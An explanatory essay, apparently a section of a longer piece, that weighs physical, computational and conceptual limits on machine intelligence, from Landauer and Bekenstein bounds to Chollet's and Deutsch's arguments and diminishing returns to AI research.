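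The Bekenstein bound limits the memory of a system of radius R and energy E to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of 5 centimetres, this is about 1.3 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole would reach the bound, and Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram in a one-litre volume is about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Laptops held about 10¹⁰ bits when he wrote.

These numbers are enormous but finite, which matters for the mathematical argument about AIXI. A computer that can hold n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so it can work in only finitely many ways, and at least one of them is best on any given measure. There is always a better machine if memory is unlimited, but a fixed amount of matter and energy in a fixed space allows a best one, which its builders can surpass only by getting more matter, energy or space.

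Signals take longer to cross a larger machine. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of the H100, and would take about 43 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. Fast nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second and many others at a tenth of that, so a signal takes between 1.5 and 15 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. A signal would therefore take only 3 to 30 times as long to cross a planet-sized computer as to cross a brain.

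The computer's parts would be much faster than neurons, though, so they would do far more while a signal crossed the machine. A neuron that fires 100 times a second fires about once while a signal crosses the brain. A processor as fast as the H100 would go through 78 million clock cycles while a signal crossed the planet. Lloyd uses a ratio like this to measure how parallel a computer is. At such a high ratio, distant parts would have to work mostly on their own and exchange results occasionally. That is fine for testing many independent ideas, but a small computer would finish sooner if each step depends on the one before.

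### Limits on neurons

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* is about whether physics prevents brains from becoming much more intelligent. Neurons produce electrical pulses by opening ion channels, tiny protein valves that heat can open or close by accident. The channels are reliable only in large numbers, and a very thin axon, the fibre that carries the pulses, doesn't have room for many. The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work when they are about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The brain's thinnest axons probably fire by accident about six times a second, and would do so more than 100 times a second if they were slightly thinner.

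Brains could grow larger instead, but then signals have further to travel. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed. The brain already uses 20% of the energy the body needs at rest, though it is only 2% of a person's weight. Communication accounts for 80% of the cortex's energy use. In larger brains, wiring also takes up a larger share of the volume. Primates have partly avoided these problems because most of their neurons stay small as their brains grow, whereas a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

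Silicon chips also face the trade-off between noise, energy and wiring. Transistors need extra energy to overcome thermal noise, and wires probably use most of a chip's power. But electrical signals travel far faster than nerve pulses, and a data centre can use megawatts of power because it doesn't have to fit in a skull or get its energy from food.

Engineers can also change a design more freely than evolution, which has to modify the parts it already has. In the early 2000s, forecasters expected current leaking through idle transistors to become the main use of power in chips. It didn't, and in the 2010s manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor with a different shape that leaks orders of magnitude less. The limits on neurons are good evidence that brains like ours cannot improve much by becoming smaller or larger, but little evidence of how much machines can improve.

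### How much room is left

Forethought's note estimates the total room left for AI to improve, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently software uses it.

| Source of improvement | Forethought's estimate of the remaining room |
|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | 10² times with the current kind of chip, 10⁶ times near Landauer's limit |
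| Chip production | 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth, and a further 10⁹ times with all the Sun's energy |

Multiplied together, these come to a factor of about 10²³ using energy captured on Earth and 10³² using all the Sun's output.

The first figure for chips comes from Ho and colleagues. For the second, Forethought divides Landauer's limit by 10 erasures per operation and compares the result with current chips, which perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. Reversible computing might allow more operations per joule than this limit. For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 300,000, or about 10⁵.

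The software estimate starts from the 10²⁴ operations that a person's brain uses to learn over a lifetime. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ operations. If each of these was as useful as one of the brain's, training would be 10⁵ times less efficient than human learning. Forethought then multiplied this by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives studying and because better algorithms than the brain's may exist. This gives a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹².

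Unlike the chip and energy estimates, the software estimate is not based on physical limits. The brain shows that one level of efficiency is possible, and any estimate beyond that is a guess about how much a designer could improve on it. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. A longer study, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives a range of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ for software efficiency gains, counting from the point when AI can do all the work of AI research. It simulates many possible futures by drawing values at random from this range, but the simulations cannot make the range more reliable, because it came largely from asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's.

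Computing could reach even a very distant limit quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10²³ in only 23 years. The rate probably won't hold that long, because it depends on rapid growth in spending as well as on better chips and software. Gaining the factor of 10⁹ from space would also mean long communication delays. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so computers spread around it could hardly work as a single mind.

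### Growth that stops below the limits of physics

Improvement could stop long before machines reach any of these limits. Ord lists lower ceilings, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and training data, which is especially short of knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Progress may stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began the process. Chalmers replied to McDermott that a machine at the limit of one technology might invent another, but it would have to be intelligent enough to do so with the technology it has.

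Ord describes how growth could level off with the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the AI's ability, k is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The first term alone gives exponential growth. The second is tiny when A is small, but it grows to match the first as A approaches K, and growth stops.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and K is 1,000. The growth rate as a share of A is k(1 − A/K), so it begins at 99.9% of k. It is 99% of k when A reaches 10, 90% at 100, 50% at 500 and 10% at 900. Someone who measured ability as it rose from 1 to 10 would see the growth rate fall by about 1%, which would be easy to miss in real data. So steady exponential growth is poor evidence that no ceiling exists, and it doesn't show where a ceiling would be.

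Ord suggests two reasons why growth might slow in this way. An AI may run out of improvements because it is nearly as good as its resources allow, or it may become so large and complicated that each change is harder to make. In the second case, the AI could stop improving well short of the best possible design.

The pace of improvement can have a limit too. Each generation of AI takes time to build, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that this time can shrink to almost nothing. Replacing the current method of making chips could take decades, and finding a better way to train models takes months. He thinks AI research might therefore speed up until each generation takes the shortest possible time, then continue at a constant exponential rate, and finally flatten near a ceiling.

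Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive limits on how fast an AI can improve from limits on power, cooling, memory and bandwidth. They give conditions under which its ability cannot become infinite in a finite time. This does not establish a ceiling, because exponential growth also stays finite at any given time but eventually passes every level.

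### Problems that no computer can solve, or solve quickly

Some limits come from logic and would remain even with unlimited energy. Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit applies to every computer, however intelligent the program it runs, and to people too unless human minds can do something that no computer can.

Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose a problem involves 200 yes-or-no choices and can only be solved by trying every combination. There are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, checking one combination per operation, would need 94 years. Each additional choice doubles the time. Increasing effective compute by a factor of 10³², Forethought's largest estimate, would allow only 106 more choices in the same time, since 2¹⁰⁶ is about 10³².

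Computer scientists have better methods than this for many problems, but for a large class of them, nobody has found a method that is fast in every case or proved that none exists. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long by any method. Even if better algorithms exist, they may be useless in practice. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, points to "galactic algorithms", which are efficient in theory but too slow on any problem of realistic size.

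Approximation makes many hard problems much less of an obstacle. Suppose a driver has to visit 100 addresses and return home by the shortest route. No known method finds the exact answer quickly in every case, but a computer can easily find the shortest network of links that joins all the addresses. The driver can follow this network, going along each link twice and skipping any address already visited. Removing one leg from the shortest route also leaves a network that joins all the addresses, so the computer's network is no longer than the shortest route. The driver's route is therefore at most twice as long as the shortest one, provided that going directly is never longer than a detour. Better methods usually get much closer to the shortest route.

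Genewein and colleagues likewise note that limits of this kind often describe only the worst case, and that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation. Approximation doesn't help with every problem, since a code-breaker who has almost all of a key may still be unable to read the message. But for many practical purposes, a good answer is nearly as useful as the best one.

### From computation to intelligence

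To derive a limit on intelligence from a limit on computation, we need to know how much intelligence a given amount of computation can produce. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving more computing power to a brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current systems good at everything. Much of their recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they might not improve as much on tasks where it can't.

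Extra computation can also go into running more copies of an AI, or running them faster, rather than making each one more intelligent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The copies and the speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for making each copy more capable. This is a rough guess, but it illustrates how a huge increase in computation might produce a much smaller increase in the intelligence of any one system.

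If the brain thinks by physical means, then human-level intelligence is physically possible in 1.4 kilograms of matter running on 20 watts. A 20-megawatt data centre has a million times as much power. It would be surprising if no machine built with that power could be more intelligent than one person, but we cannot work out from the physical limits how much more intelligent it could be or what it could achieve. Genewein and colleagues list other constraints on what a superintelligence could achieve, besides those of physics, complexity and logic: the time that experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, and ignorance of the world's exact state. They say that even with this list, it is not easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

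## The case that humans are already near the ceiling

A data centre with a million times the power of a brain might still be only slightly more intelligent than a person. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles for testing machine intelligence, believes people already turn experience into skill almost as efficiently as possible. The physicist David Deutsch believes people can already understand anything that any mind could, which would leave machines ahead only in speed and memory. Both arguments are about what intelligence is, so faster chips would not refute them.

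### Making the ball rounder

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and their culture. Improving the brain alone would therefore do little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt alone does not raise its output. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and wrote that our environment puts a hard limit on how intelligent any individual can be. In the *François Chollet* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he criticised people who treat intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, the way height is a property of a building.

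Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. He agreed that any mind needs some experience before it can control a new body or solve a new kind of problem, but saw no reason it should need much. He argued that it would hardly matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

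Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gave a definition that makes the amount of experience central. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, he argued, because an engineer can buy any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program may be good at nothing else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula for a single task is:

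intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks.

In a series of posts in March 2026, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet concluded that intelligence has a ceiling. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, since the ball eventually gets so close to a perfect sphere that further improvement is marginal. He added that smart people are not quite at the bound yet.

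A small example shows why such a ratio has a maximum. Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Ten results can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, so no learner can be sure of finding the rule with fewer than ten experiments. A person who needs 15 is two-thirds as efficient as the best possible learner. A perfect machine would save five experiments, and measuring efficiency on a different scale would not increase that saving.

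This ceiling is firmer than the one in the 2017 essay. The environment set that earlier limit, so a richer environment would raise it, but no environment lets a learner extract more information from an experiment than the experiment contains. The new ceiling also limits less. Chollet's 2019 paper deals separately with efficiency in computation, time and energy, so a machine could think a million times faster than a person without getting a higher score on his main definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Chollet compares how much data systems need, not the best performance they can reach. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich, in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

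Chollet also dismisses talk of machines with an IQ of 10,000. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls a related objection a quibble, like dismissing the idea of machines bigger than people because "largeness" is ill-defined. Chollet's own conversion ratio is also a single number, so he needs to show that it has a maximum and that people are near it.

### How near people are to the best possible learner

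The evidence for the second claim is thin. Towell's blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* mostly disagrees with Chollet, but it grants that people learn impressively from few examples and mentions that they score about 85% on ARC, while AI systems score much lower. Machines now beat that human score on the original version of the test. Chollet could reply that much of their skill comes from training data, and he might be right, but comparing people with machines would still not show how close people are to the ceiling.

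Towell takes the best possible learner to be Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction built into AIXI. Like AIXI, it is uncomputable, so nobody can run it and compare its performance with a person's. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes a similar ideal, a system that abstracts flawlessly and predicts everything that isn't random. Humans fall short of it by his definition, but we can't tell from the definition by how much.

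The best way to learn also depends on which problems the learner will meet. In his 2017 essay, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence is always specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. Towell uses the same theorem against Chollet's later claim, arguing that evolution brought human learning close to optimal only for the kinds of problems it tested. If Chollet still holds his earlier view, people may be near-optimal at learning what mattered to their ancestors but far from optimal at learning quantum chemistry.

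The theorem is weaker than either of them suggests. It counts every possible problem equally, and most possible problems have no pattern to find. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky compares ways of predicting a coin to show why some methods are still more general than others. Laplace's rule of succession says that after m heads and n tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). The rule adapts to a coin with any bias. But if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, it settles on a one-third probability of heads and never does better, while a person soon notices the repetition and predicts every toss. A learner that noticed subtler patterns would be more general than a person in the same way. If the world has many patterns that people miss, such a learner could far exceed human efficiency.

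Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are not general at all. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long held this view. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they say that the human brain covers only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. They also say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had earlier called brains "extremely general" in answer to similar arguments. The fraction is weak evidence, since any finite machine would also cover an infinitesimal share of all possible problems. The chess example is better evidence, because for centuries people couldn't tell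 how far the best human players were from the best possible play.

Smith makes a more modest claim, that people have reached the maximum at only some things. He writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better than that at recommending lunch. This is plausible for tasks where the available facts don't determine the answer, but it leaves open whether people are near the maximum in mathematics and much of science.

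### Universal explainers

Deutsch set out his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). It goes roughly like this:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. Deutsch argued in 1985 for a physical version of this principle, in which a universal computer can simulate every physical process.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, if its owner has something to write on.
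3. To understand a thing is to have a good explanation of it. Creating explanations is a kind of computation, though nobody yet knows how to program it.
4. People can already do it. They guess at explanations and criticise the guesses, and this method works on any subject, so people are "universal explainers".
5. If another mind understood something that people could not, people must lack either speed and memory, which computers can supply, or some further ability that no computer could supply. The second possibility would make part of the world inexplicable, and Deutsch compares believing in it to believing in the supernatural.

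Deutsch supports the fourth step by pointing out that universality often arrives in a single jump. Tally marks become unmanageable for large numbers, and Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger ones. Ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number, so no later system can write more. He thinks explanation works the same way. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that chimpanzees have not made the jump, because they do not create explanations at all.

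If Deutsch is right, a machine that could create explanations could understand the same things we can, however fast it ran. The first two steps of his argument are close to the computability thesis, and most computer scientists would find them unremarkable. The argument is weakest where it moves from universal computation to universal explanation.

A laptop running a spreadsheet is a universal computer, but it doesn't explain anything. The hardware determines which programs can run, and a mind's abilities also depend on which program is running. Deutsch agrees, which is why he needs the fourth step. He supports it with the record of science and the difficulty of describing a non-arbitrary limit on explanation. The record is impressive, since people whose ancestors hunted on the savannah have worked out what stars are made of. But nobody can list the explanations that no human has thought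 of, so a record of successes cannot show that there are no others.

The last step also overlooks the possibility that a person could carry out a program without understanding its answers. Suppose that someone with unlimited paper and patience worked through every step of a highly intelligent program by hand. They would eventually write down the program's answers but might understand none of them. If so, they would lack something other than speed and memory. John Searle used a similar case in 1980 to argue that following a program is not enough for understanding, but the objection here doesn't depend on whether he was right about machines. Deutsch could reply that the person could study the program until it made sense, but that assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

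### Possible in principle, but not in a lifetime

Even if people can in principle find every explanation, that doesn't determine how much time or resources they need to find one. Some very unintelligent procedures can also find every explanation in principle. A short program can list every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a valid proof. Given unlimited time, it will prove every theorem that any mathematician could prove from the same axioms. Nobody would call it the equal of a great mathematician, because it would take far longer than the age of the universe to find anything interesting.

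A hypothetical panel has 500 switches and a light. The light is on when one or three of four particular switches are up, and the other 496 switches do nothing. A notebook lists random settings of the switches and whether the light was on for each. Someone reading the notebook has to find the right four switches, but looking at any one, two or three reveals no pattern, because the light is on half the time whatever their positions.

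There are (500 × 499 × 498 × 497)/24, or about 2.6 billion, groups of four switches. A wrong group disagrees with about half the lines in the notebook, so a quick worker might rule it out in ten seconds. At that rate, checking every group would take about 3,600 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year, while an ordinary computer could do it in minutes.

Someone who knows some algebra can do much better without a computer. Each line of the notebook gives an equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than 500 lines are almost always enough to work out which switches matter. Solving the equations takes about 21 million one-digit additions, or just under three years of full-time work at one a second. (If the notebook contains many errors, this method fails and the known alternatives are much slower.)

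Two people with the same notebook, speed and memory could therefore differ by a factor of more than a thousand because one of them thought of the algebra. Deutsch could correctly reply that the other person can learn it. But a machine that thought of such methods sooner and more often than people would have an advantage beyond speed and memory. He might call this a difference in ideas, not in what people and machines can understand, but it would still matter a great deal to how capable machines could become.

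### Notebooks, computers and institutions

Tools play a large part in both Chollet's and Deutsch's arguments. Chollet wrote in 2017 that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in civilisation. In his 2026 posts, he listed the advantages that machines would have, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, and wrote that these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Deutsch likes to quote a remark attributed to Einstein, that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone.

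The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* makes a similar case about institutions. Tests usually compare an AI with one person working alone, but scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and a language that people have refined over thousands of years.

Comparing a machine with people who have their usual tools is fair, but it is hard to decide which tools to count. If an advanced AI counts as one of our tools, the claim that AI cannot surpass humans with tools is true by definition. To be informative, the claim has to be that humans can come close to what AI can do while using only notebooks, ordinary software and each other.

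Towell objects that a notebook extends a person's memory for facts but not their working memory, which lets them consider several facts together. The classic estimate is that working memory holds about seven items. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but can still think about only a few at a time. The rule for the panel of switches is easy to understand once somebody has found it, because it involves only four switches. If the light depended on complicated interactions among 200 switches, nobody could hold the whole pattern in mind at once, however good their notes.

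Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller units, often hundreds of them, and each one affects how the others fold. Researchers worked on the problem for decades with the help of supercomputers, and AlphaFold succeeded where they had failed. But people built AlphaFold, using protein structures that experimenters had measured, so Chollet could cite it as evidence for his own view. He would then be counting AI as a human tool, and would no longer be comparing humans with machines.

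Working memory is also less restrictive than Towell suggests, because a single item can contain a lot of information. A fluent reader sees a word as one item rather than a row of letters, and a physicist can think about a gas without thinking about each molecule. A good concept compresses a complicated pattern enough for a person to hold it in mind. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether all the patterns that matter can be compressed this way.

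Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that many regularities are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but still usable by a machine. He calls these "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human language and made little progress, but language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding such laws. Smith wonders whether economics or turbulence might have cloud laws too. If so, he says, Chollet is wrong, because a group of people can share only what its members can notice and put into words. Deutsch would probably say that using a pattern is not the same as understanding it, and that an explanation may still turn up. So far, language is a good example of a cloud law, but the rest of Smith's list is speculation.

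Yudkowsky uses a chess match to argue that groups of people combine their intelligence badly. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players, and he won. Yudkowsky attributes the group's loss to how slowly speech carries information between brains. One game is weak evidence, and The Conversation mentions research in which diverse groups that communicated well did better than their best member. Still, an institution cannot join its members' working memories into one, and machines can exchange far more information than people can by speaking.

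### When speed and memory become a difference in kind

Even if Deutsch is right that machines can exceed us only in speed and memory, more memory can give a machine new abilities. A device that can count only to nine cannot check whether brackets nested ten deep are correctly paired, but an otherwise identical device that counts to a hundred can. No brain or computer is strictly universal, because universality requires unlimited memory, so a real system's memory always limits which problems it can solve.

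Speed matters in a similar way when an answer is needed by a certain time. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson tried calculating a weather forecast by hand and published the result in 1922. He took about six weeks to work out the change over six hours for a small part of the map, and the answer was badly wrong. He estimated that 64,000 people calculating together could just keep pace with the weather. Richardson understood the method, but without that workforce or a computer he could not have used it to forecast anything.

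The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's 2017 essay, including that intelligence alone rarely explains the influence of great individuals. But he thought a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. Chalmers's being that repeats the Manhattan Project in a second has only human algorithms, but it would still count as a superintelligence by most definitions. Even if Deutsch's argument succeeds, it limits what minds can understand but hardly limits what they can do.

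### Whether evolution could have stopped at the top

The view that the ceiling is at the human level also faces an objection from Chalmers, who doubts that evolution has only just reached it. Our ancestors became much more intelligent over a few million years, a short time in the history of life. If that process stopped recently, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to have stopped at the maximum, especially since brains face limits on energy and wiring that are unrelated to the limits of thought.

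In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky adds a genetic reason why even the most brilliant people are a poor guide to what is possible, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to whether any primate could reach the Moon. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. So complicated new abilities have to spread gene by gene until nearly everyone has them. John von Neumann therefore had much the same mental machinery as everyone else, slightly better tuned.

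Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that evolution did stop at a ceiling, though of a different kind. Once a species has language and culture, he says, culture holds its groups together and natural selection no longer rewards higher intelligence. He concludes that aliens anywhere in the universe would have an average IQ of about 100. This seems too strong, since culture can create new selection pressures. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread after people began keeping dairy animals. But if Miles is right, we don't need a coincidence to explain why evolution stopped at the human level, and engineers could still go further.

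The coincidence objection is weaker against Deutsch, who argues that minds reach the ceiling by crossing a threshold. If every mind past the threshold can understand the same things, the first species to cross it is already at the ceiling, however recently it crossed.

This objection is harder for Chollet to answer. He could say that animals have been under pressure to learn from few examples for hundreds of millions of years, since an animal that needs many encounters with a predator to learn from them will not survive. Learning might therefore have become nearly optimal long before humans appeared. But then chimpanzees would be nearly optimal learners too, and something else, such as memory or language, must account for the gap between them and us. Chollet's bound would not limit how much further that other ability could improve. If better learning accounts for the gap, evolution went from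 chimpanzee-like ancestors to almost the best possible learner in a few million years, which is the coincidence that Chalmers finds hard to believe.

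## The case that more intelligence achieves less and less

Even if machines can become far more intelligent than people, each gain in intelligence may achieve less than the one before. This could happen in AI research, if more intelligent machines are only slightly better at designing their successors. Independently of that, it could happen in the wider world, if success there depends on data, time or luck that more thinking can't supply.

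### When each generation improves the next by less

Chalmers needs each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design it. This proportionality thesis fails in his series of shrinking gains: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The gains multiply:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214

The first three gains add up to an improvement of 18.4%. The infinitely many gains after that add only three more percentage points.

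Chalmers chose halving only as an illustration, and the ceiling is much higher if the gains shrink more slowly. The first gain is 10% in each row of this table.

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Ceiling, if the starting level is 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.65 |
| 95% | 7.0 |
| 99% | about 17,000 |

Someone who watched only the first two generations would see a gain of 10% followed by one of 9.5% or 9.9%, and could easily miss the difference. Yet the series with the 9.5% gain stops at 7 times the starting level, and the series with the 9.9% gain stops at about 17,000 times. So even if we knew returns were diminishing, we would not know whether the ceiling was near the human level.

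Chalmers expects a 10% gain to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who was only a somewhat better designer than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis would hold after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such machines. These are good objections, although Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until machines are superintelligent.

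Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas become harder to find, because the easiest are found first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell 18-fold, so manufacturers kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

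Another reason is bottlenecks. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work but not the rest, the whole program will never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but he doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He adds that energy, capital and the size of atoms limit further hardware progress. He considers it an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or even faster for a sustained period, and he thinks its supporters need to provide extraordinary evidence.

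The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because its findings depend on the choice of scale. Steady gains in Elo rating, for example, are exponential gains in strength. A score that cannot exceed 100% must level off, however good the system becomes.

The difficulty of finding ideas is a more serious problem, but chip manufacturers overcame an 18-fold fall in research productivity by increasing their research effort. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in their efficiency lets the same computers do more of it. The outcome then depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

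Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure the returns to AI research, which he defines as the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If the returns are above one, progress speeds up, and if they are below one, it slows down. His central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For progress to speed up, AI systems must also learn to do new kinds of research task quickly enough, because otherwise the work that still needs humans will hold up everything else. His estimate for this second return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns were above one in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor and come from a period when humans did most of the research.

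Returns below one would not create a ceiling. Suppose the returns are 0.5 and AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers. Each time the total research doubles, the systems become √2, or about 1.41, times as efficient. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes about 1.41 times as long as the last (2/1.41). If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes almost 23 years. After 75 years, the systems are 32 times as efficient as at the start and still improving. With returns of 1.07, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the one before.

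Tadepalli's equations contain no ceiling, so his estimates cannot show whether one exists. The estimates also come from only a few years of AI research, so Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies to them too. Returns that are above one today might fall below one after many more doublings.

Thorstad argues against the idea that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but he does not claim that progress will stop. He calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That is too slow to be called an explosion, but a thousandfold increase would still leave humans far behind. If he is right, superintelligence might take much longer to arrive than Good and Chalmers expected, and there might still be no ceiling.

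### Forecasts that no mind could make

The value of intelligence also depends on the problems it has to solve. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict such a system only marginally further ahead than today's humans and computers can.

Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches a certain size. If meteorologists measure today's weather a thousand times more accurately, the initial error is a thousand times smaller, but it grows back to about its old size after ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or 20 days. The thousandfold improvement therefore extends useful forecasts by only 20 days. A millionfold improvement adds 40 days, and adding a year would require measurements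 about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate.

If errors double at a constant rate, forecasts have no absolute limit, but each extra day takes more effort than the last. The real atmosphere may be harder to predict. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so measuring finer details brings smaller and smaller benefits. If one improvement adds four days to the forecast, the next two days, the next one day, and so on, all the improvements together never add more than eight days. Forecasts then have an absolute limit, for the same reason that Chalmers's series of shrinking gains has one. Lorenz put the limit for weather at roughly two to three weeks.

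Chaos is less of an obstacle to someone who can keep making corrections. A driver doesn't need to predict every turn of the steering wheel before setting out. Sensitivity to small changes can even help, because a small push at the right moment can have a large effect. Amodei's own example of chaos is the motion of three bodies under gravity. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used the combined gravity of the Earth and the Moon to send ISEE-3, an old spacecraft with little fuel left, to a comet.

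Some processes are hard to predict even when nobody makes any measurement errors. It takes one division to find out which day comes a million days after a Monday. Since 1,000,000 = 7 × 142,857 + 1, the answer is Tuesday. But suppose that someone draws a long row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and then colours a new row below it, and another below that, always by the same rule:

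- If the cell above and to the left is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black.
- If the cell above and to the left is black, the new cell is black only when both of those other cells are white.

Nobody knows how to find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row with much less work than filling in all the rows above it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied this rule in the 1980s, calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut gives the answer much sooner than running it step by step. He believes that this rule is an example, but nobody has proved it.

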